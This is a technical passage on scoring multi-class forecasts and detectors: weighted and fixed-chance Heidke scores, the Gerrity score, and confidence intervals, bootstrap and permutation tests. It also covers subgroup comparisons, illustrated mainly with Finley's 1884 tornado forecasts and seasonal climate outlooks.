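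If B matters more than the other classes, the analyst can give it more weight. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) computes an overall kappa from the agreement on each class, using weights the analyst chooses. Tripling the weight of B in the first example lowers the overall score from 0.602 to 0.526. According to Murphy, Clayton first averaged Gilbert's score over types of weather in proportion to their frequency, then argued in 1891 for weighting each type by its importance, "even though the weighting be somewhat arbitrary".

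The number of classes also affects the score. Merging A and B in the first example raises the HSS to 0.70, and merging A and C lowers it to 0.375. A three-class score therefore cannot be compared with a five-class score, even for the same detector on the same cases.

The small tables do not show which classes the detector confuses. *Winter Precipitation Type Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) evaluates a machine-learning model that distinguishes rain, snow, ice pellets and freezing rain. When freezing rain fell, the model's second and third most common predictions were ice pellets and rain. Both are misses for freezing rain, but a driver who expects ice pellets is probably better prepared for an icy road than one who expects rain. An older technique in the same comparison, the modified area method, had a very high hit probability for freezing rain, partly because it predicted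 freezing rain far too often, which also caused many false alarms.

### Fixing chance in advance

The ordinary HSS takes its chance level from the test cases, which can cause problems in a small or one-sided sample. If a whole country has a warm winter and forecasters correctly predicted warmth everywhere, C and E are both 1, and the HSS is zero divided by zero. METplus' *Appendix C Verification Measures* cautions that the totals properly represent a random forecast only if the data set is large enough.

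The US Climate Prediction Center avoids the problem in its seasonal forecasts by fixing chance in advance. It divides the climate of a 30-year base period into three equally common classes: below, near and above normal. A guess should be right a third of the time, so

fixed-chance HSS = (C − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

This is 0.625 for the invented table, compared with 0.602 for the ordinary score. The Climate Prediction Center multiplies the result by 100, and its *Skill Score Explanation* gives a scale from −50, when every forecast is wrong, to 100.

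A chance level of one third makes sense only if the classes are about equally common. By default, METplus sets the chance level to 1/K for K classes, or one half for a two-class table. With that setting, Finley's tornado forecasts would score 0.93 and never predicting a tornado would score 0.96, which is the same fault Gilbert found in Finley's percentages.

The Canadian Meteorological Centre calculates two versions of the score for its seasonal forecasts. HSS1 fixes the probability of being right by chance at 40% for a forecast of below or above normal and 20% for a forecast of near normal. HSS2 calculates the number expected to be right by chance from the row and column totals, as the ordinary score does. If A, B and C in the invented table stand for below, near and above normal, the number expected under HSS1 is 0.4 × 160 + 0.2 × 40 = 72, and the score is (150 − 72)/(200 − 72) = 0.609.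 HSS2 is 0.602.

Of the two Canadian versions, HSS1 is higher when the forecasts favour classes that turn out to be more common than expected. It therefore gives forecasters credit for anticipating an unusually warm season, as Clayton and Murphy wanted, while HSS2 does not. But HSS1 gives the same credit to forecasters who favoured the right classes by luck, and one season is too little evidence to tell foresight from luck.

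### How forecasters can exploit the fixed version

Livezey (2004), in *The Gerrity equitable skill score as a near optimal alternative*, severely criticised the Climate Prediction Center's modified score. He wrote that forecasters could manipulate it in several ways, that it was inconsistent with related scores, and that its rewards did not depend on the size of an error or the difficulty of a forecast.

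A forecaster can raise their fixed-chance HSS by exploiting a change in the climate. If warming has made "above normal" occur in half of all cases, someone who always predicts it will have a fixed-chance HSS of (0.5 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.25 without looking at any data, while their ordinary HSS would be zero. Wilks, in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, found that those years were warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 base period, while the official outlooks were too cool and too dry. A more recent base period reduces the problem but cannot remove it while the climate keeps changing.

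A forecaster can also choose where to make a forecast. Where the center's forecasters see no clear signal, they give all three classes equal chances. One version of the score counts each such place as a third of a hit, and another leaves those places out. The center's formulas imply that the score over all places equals the score where forecasters chose a class, multiplied by the share of places where they did so. If forecasters choose a class in 60% of places and are right in every one, the score over all places is 60.

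*Seasonal Verification Part 2*, a post on a US government climate blog, points out that the two versions reward opposite habits. Suppose a forecaster has a 60% chance of naming the right class in 20 places and a 40% chance in 80 others. These are the expected scores, on the scale where 100 is perfect:

| The forecaster names a class in | Score where a class was named | Score over all places |
|---|---|---|
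| the 20 best places only | 40 | 8 |
| all 100 places | 16 | 16 |

The version of the score that leaves out equal chances favours naming a class only where confidence is highest. The version that includes them favours naming a class wherever its probability is even slightly above one third. Since the likeliest of three classes always has a probability of at least one third, a forecaster maximising that version would almost never report having no signal. From 1995 until the post appeared, the average score was about 22 without the equal-chances places and 12 with them.

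Livezey recommended that the center adopt the Gerrity score instead of the Heidke score. The center had defended the Heidke score as long established and familiar to its users. Livezey answered that digital records made it easy to recalculate the whole history of scores, and that the center's customers "generally don't understand the Heidke score anyway". But NOAA's *U.S. Temperature Forecasts Skill 2.0 (Updated Observational Dataset)*, last updated in April 2024, still rates seasonal temperature outlooks by a 48-month running mean of the Heidke score, calculated only for regions where forecasters made a prediction.

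### Giving partial credit for near misses

The HSS depends only on the diagonal and the row and column totals, so it treats all errors alike. If the classes have an order, such as below, near and above normal, most users would rather have a forecast that is wrong by one class than by two. Clayton made this objection to Gilbert's score in 1889.

The Gerrity score, which J. P. Gerrity published in 1992, uses the order of the classes. Three ordered classes have two boundaries, one between A and B and the other between B and C. At each boundary, let P be the share of cases that the reference places below it. A case earns

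- (1 − P)/P if the detector and the reference are both below the boundary,
- P/(1 − P) if both are above it,
- −1 if they are on opposite sides.

With these rewards, the average over all cases is the PSS for that boundary. The Gerrity score gives each case the mean of its two rewards. In the invented table, P is 0.325 at the lower boundary, so the rewards for being on the correct side are 2.08 below and 0.48 above. At the upper boundary P is 0.525, and the rewards are 0.90 and 1.11. The scoring matrix is then

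| | Reference: A | Reference: B | Reference: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: A | (2.08 + 0.90)/2 = 1.49 | (−1 + 0.90)/2 = −0.05 | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 |
| Detector: B | −0.05 | (0.48 + 0.90)/2 = 0.69 | (0.48 − 1)/2 = −0.26 |
| Detector: C | −1 | −0.26 | (0.48 + 1.11)/2 = 0.79 |

Multiplying each count by its reward, adding the results and dividing by 200 gives a Gerrity score of 0.679. This is the mean of the Peirce scores at the two boundaries, 0.658 and 0.699. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) gives the reward matrix for any number of classes, where there is always one fewer boundary than classes. Like the Peirce score, the Gerrity score is equitable.

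Unlike the HSS, the Gerrity score depends on the order of the classes. If the true order were B, A, C, the 20 confusions between B and C would become errors of two classes. The Gerrity score would fall to 0.537, but the HSS would stay at 0.602.

Kluepfel (2004), in *Equitable Skill Score Use in the U.S. National Weather Service*, describes the Gerrity score as giving a large reward for correct forecasts of rare events and a small one for common events. This is true of rare classes at the ends of the scale but often not of those in the middle. In the invented table, B is the rarest class, yet a hit on it scores only 0.69, compared with 1.49 for A and 0.79 for C. With three classes, a hit on the middle one scores the least, however rare it is, as long as neither end class contains more than half the cases. This is because the middle class is a safe forecast that can never be wrong by more than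 one class. The Gerrity score therefore hides the detector's weakness on B even more than the HSS does.

Rare classes at the ends of the scale can dominate the score. In an example from Kluepfel, only one of 61 cases belongs to the top class. A hit in that class scores 30.5, while a hit in the bottom class scores 0.52. The one top-class hit therefore adds 30.5/61 = 0.5 to the final score.

National wind forecasts in seven classes show a milder form of the same effect. In 2001 the forecasters correctly predicted one of the nine winds above 32 knots, and the Gerrity score for all 28,064 forecasts was 0.38. In 2004 they correctly predicted eight out of ten, and the score for 27,691 forecasts was 0.53. The hit probability for the top class therefore rose from 0.11 to 0.80. Seven classes have six boundaries, so if false alarms for such winds remained rare, this rise contributes about 0.69/6 =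 0.11 of the 0.15 increase in the score. Most of the apparent improvement may therefore come from about ten cases of strong wind a year.

The National Weather Service first based the rewards on one fixed climatology for all areas and months. From September 2002 it calculated them from the sample each user requested, which made scores for small samples volatile. A long climatology gives steadier rewards but may no longer match the present climate. Kluepfel also notes that the Gerrity score does not work for wind direction, because compass directions form a circle and have no lowest or highest class.

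Rainfall forecasters may know the Gerrity score in another form, SEEPS, which is an error score for three ordered classes (dry, light and heavy precipitation). *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) proves that SEEPS equals the Gerrity reward for a perfect forecast minus the reward for the actual forecast. If both scores use the same climatological frequencies, publishing both gives no more information than publishing one. Barnston's 1992 equitable adjustment of the Heidke score belongs to the same family.

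As with the PSS, the rewards in all these matrices depend on how often the classes occur, not on how much harm the errors do. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) offers an alternative for ordered classes. The analyst chooses a risk parameter for a particular use, and this parameter sets how probable an event must be before the forecaster should predict it. This framework is usually better for official warnings, provided that the service can say how it weighs misses against false alarms.

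### When to report the full table

Finley's critics had no agreed way to score more than two classes. Gilbert limited his score to two alternatives, while Peirce said he had a solution for more. Doolittle doubted that one existed, writing that "no single numerical expression can be a proper solution of such a problem". The number of independent counts that a single score would have to summarize supports Doolittle. Once the number of cases is known, a two-class table has three independent counts, a three-class table eight and a six-class table 35.

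Murphy reproduces Clayton's full table for the Blue Hill forecasts, with forecasts in the rows and outcomes in the columns. The forecasters never predicted heavy rain.

| | Fair | Cloudy | Light rain | Rain | Heavy rain | Snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 85 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 99 |
| Cloudy | 9 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Light rain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rain | 7 | 6 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 33 |
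| Snow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 103 | 19 | 4 | 17 | 1 | 10 | 154 |

The forecasts were right in 69% of cases, compared with 47% by chance, so the HSS is a respectable 0.41. But this score doesn't show how well the forecasters predicted snow. They predicted only two of the ten snowfalls and called for fair weather before five of them. They also forecast "rain" in all four cases of light rain, a much less serious error that counts just as heavily in the HSS. Clayton valued the table because it showed at a glance where the forecasts needed improvement and how often each kind of weather occurred, and because anyone could still apply a formula to it. A reader can also merge its classes, as in the earlier comparison of precipitation with no precipitation.

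A single score is enough to track one detector over time or to rank many detectors on the same cases and classes. An analyst should print the full table whenever it fits on the page, especially when some classes are rare or some confusions are much more harmful than others. With dozens of classes, it is more practical to release the counts as a file and print the hit probability, the false alarm ratio and the most frequent confusions for each class. Each of these figures should appear with its number of cases. For example, the 20% hit probability for snow at Blue Hill comes from only ten snowfalls.

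## How precise a score is, given the number of events

A test score only estimates how a detector would do over an unlimited number of similar cases. When events are rare, the precision of that estimate depends much more on the number of events than on the total number of cases. The Blue Hill forecasters, for example, predicted two of ten snowfalls, which is a plausible result for any true hit probability from about 6% to 51%.

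Finley made 2803 tornado forecasts, but his hit probability, H, comes from only the 51 cases in which a tornado occurred. His false-alarm probability, F, comes from the other 2752. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Confidence Intervals and Regions* (Kerekes, 2008) gives a similar example from the search for targets in aerial and satellite images, where researchers often publish detection rates without error bars. With 200 target pixels and 100,000 background pixels, the uncertainty in H still spans about 0.2.

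In the same example, F is precise in absolute terms because there are so many background pixels, but its relative precision depends on the number of false alarms. One false alarm in 100,000 pixels is compatible with a true rate between 0.03 and 5.6 per 100,000, whereas 5000 false alarms fix the rate to within 3%.

### The Wilson interval for H and F

Let p be the observed share and m the number of cases behind it, so that for H, m is the number of events. The textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96√[p(1 − p)/m]. It is unreliable because its width is calculated from p, which is itself an estimate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that when the true share is 0.005, a realistic value for F, the interval contains the true value 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The rate drops because exactly one false alarm gives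 an upper limit just above 0.005 with 591 cases and just below it with 592.

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, calculates the error from each candidate for the true value instead. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. Solving for the two ends, with z = 1.96, gives

(p + z²/2m ± z√[p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²]) / (1 + z²/m)

For Finley's forecasts the results are

| | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
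|---|---|---|---|
| H | 28 of 51 events | 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| F | 72 of 2752 non-events | 0.026 | 0.021 to 0.033 |
| False alarm ratio | 72 of 100 alarms | 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.80 |

The 95% means that, over many tests, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval allows only for chance in which cases came up, not for errors in the reference or for a threshold that the analyst tuned on the test cases.

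*Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) compares how often each method's interval contains the true value, averaged over the whole range of true values. With five cases, the textbook interval contains it 64% of the time and Wilson's 95.5%. With 50 cases, the textbook figure is still only 90%. The so-called exact interval is wider than it needs to be, and contains the true value 99% of the time with five cases. Agresti and Coull's shortcut is to add two hits and two misses to the counts, then use the textbook formula. For Finley, this gives 30 hits from 55 events, and the interval is again 0.41 to 0.68.

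The METplus verification software uses Wilson's interval for H and F, but its *Appendix D Confidence Intervals* misprints the formula. The printed version would put Finley's H at about 4.

The Peirce skill score (PSS) is H − F, so its variance is the sum of the variances of H and F. Stephenson uses this to calculate a standard error of about 0.07 for Finley's PSS of 0.52, which gives an interval of 0.39 to 0.66. H accounts for 99.8% of the variance, so more tornado-free days would have made almost no difference to the precision.

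### What five hits from five events establish

If a detector catches all five events in a test, the textbook interval for its hit probability runs from 1 to 1, which wrongly implies that five events are enough to show it never misses. When all m events are hits, the lower end of Wilson's interval is m/(m + 3.84), or 0.57 for five events. The exact method gives 0.48.

Catching all five events is good evidence that a detector is not poor. One with a true H of 0.3 would do so only about once in 400 tests, and one with an H of 0.5 once in 32. But a detector with an H of 0.8 would do so in a third of tests, and one with an H of 0.9 in 59% of them. Five events are therefore too few to tell whether the detector misses one event in five or one in a hundred. A detector has to catch about 35 events without a miss for the lower limit to reach 0.9.

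The size of the whole test does not change this. If the five events were among 100,000 cases, F would be known very precisely, but the lower limit for H would still be 0.57.

### The standard error of the Heidke skill score

The Heidke skill score (HSS) is the same statistic as Cohen's kappa. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) gives a large-sample formula for its standard error. Psychologists already had this formula when Stephenson wrote in 2000 that he thought the sampling distribution of the HSS was probably difficult, if not impossible, to calculate analytically.

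In the two-class case, the formula is easiest to use if the analyst first gives each case a value v, where s is the base rate and q the alarm rate:

- hit: v = 1 − (1 − HSS)(s + q)
- correct rejection: v = 1 − (1 − HSS)(2 − s − q)
- false alarm: v = −(1 − HSS)(1 + s − q)
- miss: v = −(1 − HSS)(1 − s + q)

Cases with a v above the average pull the score up, and cases below it pull the score down. With E as the share correct by chance,

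standard error of HSS = (standard deviation of v) / [(1 − E)√n]

For Finley's table the standard deviation of v is 0.141, 1 − E is 0.0526 and √n is 52.9, so the standard error is 0.051. His HSS of 0.355 therefore has a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.45. The four kinds of case contribute very unequally to the uncertainty:

| | Cases | v | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 28 | 0.965 | 75% |
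| False alarms | 72 | −0.633 | 18% |
| Misses | 23 | −0.656 | 7% |
| Correct rejections | 2680 | −0.255 | less than 0.01% |

Adding 10,000 quiet winter cases to the table would reduce the standard error only from 0.051 to 0.050. The three-class detector in the previous section was tested on only 200 cases, but none of its classes was rare. The multi-class version of the formula gives the detector's HSS of 0.602 a standard error of 0.047, slightly smaller than Finley's.

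Cohen's 1960 formula, √[C(1 − C)/n]/(1 − E), where C is the share correct, is simpler but usually overestimates the standard error. It gives 0.065 for Finley's forecasts. Fleiss and colleagues traced the overestimate to contradictory assumptions about which totals in the table were fixed.

The 1969 formula assumes a sample large enough for the score to follow a bell curve. If Finley had collected a tenth as much data, with 3 hits, 7 false alarms, 2 misses and 268 correct rejections, the HSS would be 0.39 and the standard error 0.16, for a nominal interval of 0.07 to 0.70. But with the totals fixed, one hit more or less would change the score by 0.14, which is too coarse for a bell curve. The formula also fails when there are no misses or false alarms, because it gives a standard error of zero however few events there were.

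### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of almost any score by drawing new samples from the test cases. Mason (2008), in *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, and the METplus documentation describe much the same procedure:

1. List all n cases, each with the detector's answer and the reference's answer side by side.
2. Draw n cases at random from the list, returning each one before the next draw. Some cases will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
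3. Count the drawn cases in a new contingency table and calculate the score.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a few thousand times.
5. Sort the scores. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% are the ends of the 95% interval.

The two answers for each case must stay together, because the detector should be as good in the new samples as in the original. For Finley, most resamples would contain between 37 and 65 tornado cases, and the interval for the HSS should be close to the one from the formula. According to METplus, intervals read straight from the sorted scores tend to be too narrow. METplus also offers a corrected version, called BCa, which adjusts for bias and uneven variance but requires more computing.

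If the classes are defined relative to the sample, as with "above the median", Mason advises recalculating the boundary in every resample. A fixed boundary, such as the freezing point, stays the same.

When events are few, some resamples contain none. For a large test with m events, the fraction of such resamples is about e⁻ᵐ, which is 14% for two events, 5% for three and 0.7% for five. In these resamples, H is zero divided by zero, so both H and the PSS are undefined. The HSS is zero if there was at least one alarm.

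Software handles resamples without events in different ways, which can affect the result. *Percentile bootstrap for 2 by 2 table* (Pocernich) documents an R function that by default adds 0.01 to every cell to avoid dividing by zero. In a resample without events, this makes H equal to 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, regardless of the detector's performance. It is better to leave H undefined in these resamples and report how often this happened. Another option is to resample the events and non-events separately, so that every resample has the original number of each. This works well for H, F and the PSS, but it understates the uncertainty of the HSS, which also depends on the base rate.

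The bootstrap cannot produce an outcome that the test never contained. If the detector caught five events out of five, every resample with any events has an H of 1, and the interval is again 1 to 1. For H and F, Wilson's interval is easier and safer. The bootstrap is more useful for the HSS and for scores that have no interval formula, if the test contains a reasonable number of events, hits and misses.

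### Testing whether chance could have done as well

A permutation test starts by assuming that the detector has no skill. The analyst keeps the reference fixed, shuffles the detector's answers among the cases and calculates the HSS, repeating this several thousand times. Unlike the bootstrap, shuffling separates each answer from its outcome. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an HSS at least as high as the detector's actual HSS.

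Shuffles of Finley's forecasts average 1.8 hits, as calculated earlier. The standard deviation of their HSS is 0.018, and a second formula from Fleiss and colleagues, for two sets of answers with no association, gives the same value. Only 3% of shuffles produce five or more hits, or an HSS of at least 0.04. The highest-scoring of 10,000 shuffles would probably have eight or nine hits and an HSS of no more than about 0.10, far below Finley's 0.355. If no shuffle reaches Finley's score, the analyst should report the p-value as less than 1 in 10,000, because a finite number of shuffles cannot show that it is zero.

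For a two-class table, the hypergeometric distribution gives the probability without any shuffling. For Finley it is the 6 × 10⁻²⁹ mentioned earlier.

A p-value depends on the size of the sample as well as the strength of the skill, so a tiny p-value does not necessarily mean great skill. Mason prefers confidence intervals for this reason. Mason rounds Finley's record to 30 hits from 50 tornadoes and 100 alarms in 2800 cases, and puts the probability of getting 30 or more hits by chance at about 10⁻³². With a tenth of the data (five tornadoes and ten alarms in 280 cases), the probability of hitting all five by chance is 2 × 10⁻⁸. That is about 10²⁴ times larger, even though the hit probability H has risen from 0.6 to 1.

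Random forecasts have an expected HSS of zero, but in a small test an individual guesser can still score highly. Imagine 50 cases with two events, and a detector that raises two alarms at random:

| Hits | Probability | HSS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | −0.04 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1 |

The average is exactly zero, because small losses in most tests balance large gains in a few. But about one useless detector in 13 would score 0.48 or more, which is better than Finley's score.

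Scores for ordinary seasonal forecasts can also be imprecise. Mason examined 30 years of rainfall forecasts for Brisbane. Their correlation with the observed rainfall was 0.35, with a bootstrap interval from −0.13 to 0.63, so the forecasts may have been quite good or useless.

### Cases that are not separate trials

The calculations so far treat the cases as independent, but Finley's were not. He forecast for 18 districts from the same weather map, and one storm system could bring tornadoes to several of them. If he read the map correctly, he might get several hits at once, and if he misread it, several misses. The 51 tornado cases therefore contain less information than 51 unrelated ones, and the true interval for H is wider than 0.41 to 0.68.

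Suppose that the m events fall into groups of about k, and that r is the correlation between the results (hit or miss) of two events in the same group. The effective number of events is then roughly

m / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If Finley's tornadoes came in groups of k = 3 with a correlation of r = 0.5, his 51 events would give about the same precision as 25 independent events, and the interval for H would widen to 0.36 to 0.72. These values of k and r are invented, because his published totals do not show which tornadoes belonged together. For H, r is the correlation between the detector's results, hit or miss, on events in the same group. Events that arrive together do not reduce the precision of H if the detector's success on one is unrelated to its success on the next.

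Dividing the cases more finely makes the problem worse. In the example with 200 target pixels, Kerekes counts individual pixels, partly to get a larger sample, and assumes they are independent. If those pixels belonged to 20 vehicles, and the detector always caught a whole vehicle or none of it, the sample would contain only 20 independent events.

Successive times are also related. If each value in a series depends only on the previous one, with correlation r between neighbours, n cases are worth about n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent cases when estimating an average. *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, by Briggs and Ruppert, examines 321 daily forecasts for Oklahoma City, where rain followed 27% of wet days and 19% of dry days. The difference, 0.08, is the correlation between one day and the next, so the 321 days are worth about 273 independent days for estimating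 the frequency of rain. With hourly data and a correlation of 0.8, nine hours would be worth only one independent hour.

The ordinary bootstrap ignores these connections because it draws cases one at a time. Gilleland (2010), in *Confidence Intervals for Forecast Verification*, says that people often neglect its assumptions because they mistakenly believe it has none. The remedy is to draw larger units, which for Finley's forecasts would be whole days, each with all its districts and both forecast times. The analyst would draw as many days as the original record contains and combine their counts in one table. This keeps districts on the same day together, so the variation between resamples reflects the differences between good and bad days.

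If one day's weather affects the next, the units should be blocks of several consecutive days. METplus recommends circular blocks for such series, so that a block starting on the last day of the record continues with the first. Blocks should be long enough to be nearly independent of each other, but short enough to leave a good number of them. A record with only six blocks cannot give a reliable interval, however many cases each block contains.

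In a permutation test, the analyst can swap the complete alarm maps of different days instead of shuffling individual alarms. This preserves the tendency of alarms to occur in neighbouring districts. It also keeps each district's number of alarms the same, so a forecaster gets no credit merely for knowing where tornadoes are common. Mason warns that shuffles that ignore these geographical differences make the p-value too small. If successive days are related, the analyst should move blocks of days together.

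Dependence over time can be weaker in the difference between two detectors' scores than in either score. *Contingency-table based statistical significance calculations in our Vx* (Moninger) describes a US precipitation verification system that stores a contingency table for each model and each hour. Each model's Gilbert's ratio of verification was strongly related from one hour to the next, but the difference between the models was not, presumably because the same hours were difficult for both. The system therefore swaps whole hourly tables between the models at random and makes no further correction for dependence over time. Swapping whole tables keeps all the places in an hour together, but other pairs of detectors may need blocks longer than an hour.

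### How many events a test needs

An analyst can estimate the number of events needed before collecting any data. Setting the half-width of the textbook interval to the desired margin w and solving for m gives

m = 1.96² × H(1 − H) / w²

This is accurate enough for planning, but the final interval should be a Wilson interval. H is unknown in advance, but a guess of 0.5 gives the largest answer, so it is safe.

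| Expected H | Events for ±0.10 | Events for ±0.05 | Finley seasons for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 384 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 61 | 246 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 138 | 2.7 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many events. Finley's 51 tornado cases from one spring gave a margin of about 0.13, so he would have needed nearly two such seasons to know his H to within 0.10 and more than seven to know it to within 0.05. When H is close to 1, the interval extends further below H than above it, so the planned margin is too small on the lower side. For example, 36 hits from 40 events give an H of 0.90 with an interval from 0.77 to 0.96.

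Non-events are usually plentiful, but if the relative error of F matters, the analyst should plan for a sample large enough to produce the required number of false alarms. About 96 false alarms are needed to know a small F to within 20% of its value. Finley's 72 false alarms gave F to within about 23%.

A pilot test can provide a first standard error for the HSS. If the base rate and the detector stay the same, the standard error then shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so Finley's interval of ±0.10 would become ±0.05 after four similar seasons. Cantor develops sample-size calculations for kappa from the 1969 variance formula.

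A laboratory test can reach the required number of events sooner by including events more often than they would occur naturally, as Cazares suggested for threat detectors. The analyst then has to recalculate the HSS at the realistic base rate. Weather forecasters can only wait longer or cover a larger area, and events in neighbouring districts are not all independent. If related events provide only as much information as half as many independent ones, every figure in the planning table doubles.

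## Splitting the results by subgroup and testing the differences

A pooled score can hide large differences. Finley's Heidke skill score (HSS) of 0.355 for the spring of 1884 combines periods that score as low as 0.17 and as high as 0.66. CAWCR warns that pooling also biases the result towards the conditions that supplied the most cases, such as regions with many weather stations or days without severe weather. But splitting the cases can create differences as well as reveal them, because each subgroup has fewer events and its scores vary more by chance. The following procedure reduces that danger:

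1. Choose the subgroups, and the scores to compare, before looking at the results.
2. Build a contingency table for each subgroup and check that the tables add up to the pooled one.
3. Print the four counts for every subgroup.
4. Calculate the hit probability (H), the false-alarm probability (F) and the HSS, each with an interval.
5. Test whether the subgroups differ by more than chance would produce.
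6. Only then look for explanations.

Analysts who divide the cases in enough ways will eventually find a large gap between subgroups. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes an algorithm that searches for groups of patients for whom a clinical risk model is badly calibrated. It cautions that the estimates for small groups can be unstable and hard to reproduce, and explains how to check them on independent data. A subgroup found by searching remains a hypothesis until analysts test it on cases that were not used in the search.

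### Finley's four periods

Finley published separate results for March, April and two sets of May forecasts. The May morning forecasts covered 16 hours and the afternoon forecasts covered eight. The brackets contain 95% intervals, calculated by the methods in the previous section.

| | a | b | c | d | H | F | HSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6 | 37 | 7 | 721 | 0.46 (0.23 to 0.71) | 0.049 (0.036 to 0.067) | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.34) |
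| April | 11 | 14 | 3 | 906 | 0.79 (0.52 to 0.92) | 0.015 (0.009 to 0.025) | 0.56 (0.37 to 0.74) |
| May, 8 hours | 8 | 2 | 6 | 542 | 0.57 (0.33 to 0.79) | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.013) | 0.66 (0.44 to 0.88) |
| May, 16 hours | 3 | 19 | 7 | 511 | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.60) | 0.036 (0.023 to 0.055) | 0.17 (−0.02 to 0.35) |
| All | 28 | 72 | 23 | 2680 | 0.55 (0.41 to 0.68) | 0.026 (0.021 to 0.033) | 0.355 (0.26 to 0.45) |

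Murphy gives the number of forecasts for March as 774, but it should be 771, the sum of 43 tornado forecasts and 728 others. His figure of 94.3% correct for that month is also based on 771, and the four periods add up to 2803 only with 771 for March.

The hit probabilities range from 0.30 to 0.79, but each comes from only 10 to 14 events. A chi-square test compares the hits in each period with the number expected if H had been the same throughout. With m events in a period and the pooled H of 0.549,

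χ² = sum over periods of (a − mH)² / [mH(1 − H)]

In April, for example, 14 events would have produced 7.7 hits at the pooled rate, and Finley had 11. The four periods contribute 0.40, 3.17, 0.03 and 2.50, for a total of 6.1. With three degrees of freedom, chance alone would produce a total at least this large about 11% of the time (p = 0.11). The counts therefore do not clearly show that H changed, but the intervals are wide enough that it could have changed a lot.

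The same calculation for F, with false alarms in place of hits and non-events in place of events, gives 32.3 and a p-value below 0.001. At the pooled rate, March would have had about 20 false alarms instead of 37, and the May afternoons 14 instead of 2.

### Testing whether the Heidke scores are equal

The HSS needs a different test because it is not a simple share of cases. It is the same statistic as Cohen's kappa, so an analyst can use tests written for kappa. The R Project's *Test the Homogeneity of Kappa Statistics*, a software package's help pages, lists five of them.

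The simplest test is named after Fleiss. The analyst averages the subgroup scores, weighting each by 1 divided by its squared standard error. The analyst then divides each score's distance from that average by the score's standard error, squares the results and adds them to get the test statistic. For Finley's four subgroups, the standard errors are 0.073, 0.096, 0.113 and 0.094, and the weighted average is 0.342. The test statistic is 20.6 on three degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

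*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes another test, by Donner, Eliasziw and Klar. It sorts the cases in each subgroup into agreements on "yes", agreements on "no" and disagreements, and compares these counts with those expected if every subgroup had the same kappa. For Finley's forecasts, the test statistic is 18.4 and the p-value is about 0.0004. The test counts both misses and false alarms as disagreements, which suits two interchangeable readers better than a forecaster who warns too often. Both tests are approximate, and with so few events the precise p-values are not very reliable.

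Finley's Heidke scores can differ clearly between periods even when his hit probabilities do not, because false alarms also affect the score. If he had caught exactly 54.9% of the tornado cases in every period and raised the same false alarms, his scores would have been 0.23, 0.42, 0.64 and 0.30, and most of the pattern across periods would have remained.

### Clustered days and the longer forecasts

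The chi-square tests assume independent cases, but Finley's tornadoes and warnings both tended to cluster. Murphy reports that Hazen distinguished ordinary days from about 50 "special days" when tornadoes were "very likely to occur". Curtis observed that the area favourable for tornadoes on a given day is usually a single connected region.

Allowing for this clustering would lower both test statistics. The conclusion about H was already uncertain and would not change, but the conclusion about F is less secure than its p-value suggests. The difference in F would no longer be significant at the 5% level if clustering had multiplied its variance by slightly more than four. By the formula for effective sample size, a correlation of about 0.18 between false alarms on the same map would increase the variance that much. At that correlation, each false alarm would have shared its map with three or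 four others on average. Finley's published totals don't show whether this happened.

The 16-hour forecasts also predict a different event from the 8-hour forecasts. They covered 7 a.m. to 11 p.m., while the 8-hour forecasts covered 3 p.m. to 11 p.m., so a tornado after 3 p.m. could count in both tables. The longer period should therefore contain at least as many tornado cases as the shorter one, but Finley's tables have 10 for the longer period and 14 for the shorter. There are 18 fewer 16-hour forecasts than 8-hour forecasts, which suggests that one day is missing. Unless at least four tornado cases fell on that day, Finley must have assigned tornadoes to the two periods in some other way.

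Given these cautions, the periods most probably differ in how readily Finley warned. He issued alarms in 5.6% of cases in March, 2.7% in April and 1.8% on the May afternoons. He may have become more selective with practice, or the signs of a tornado may have been clearer later in the season. His false alarms were common again in the May morning forecasts, which extended up to 16 hours ahead. The counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the completeness of the tornado reports may also have changed between periods.

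### Extreme scores in small groups

Suppose a forecaster covers 20 regions with 10 events in each, and the true H is 0.55 everywhere. Each region's observed H then has a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45/10) = 0.157. The highest and lowest of 20 such values are on average 3.7 standard deviations apart, or about 0.6. The best region will typically have eight or nine hits in its 10 events and the worst two or three, although the forecaster is equally good in both. With 100 events in each region, the average gap between best and worst shrinks to 0.19.

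If the groups differ in size, the small ones will tend to fill both ends of any ranking. A region that came top by luck will probably do worse in the next test, and one that came bottom by luck will probably do better, even if nobody changes anything. Even a few groups can produce a wide spread by chance. Four periods the size of Finley's with the same true H would differ by about 0.29 between best and worst, compared with the 0.49 he recorded.

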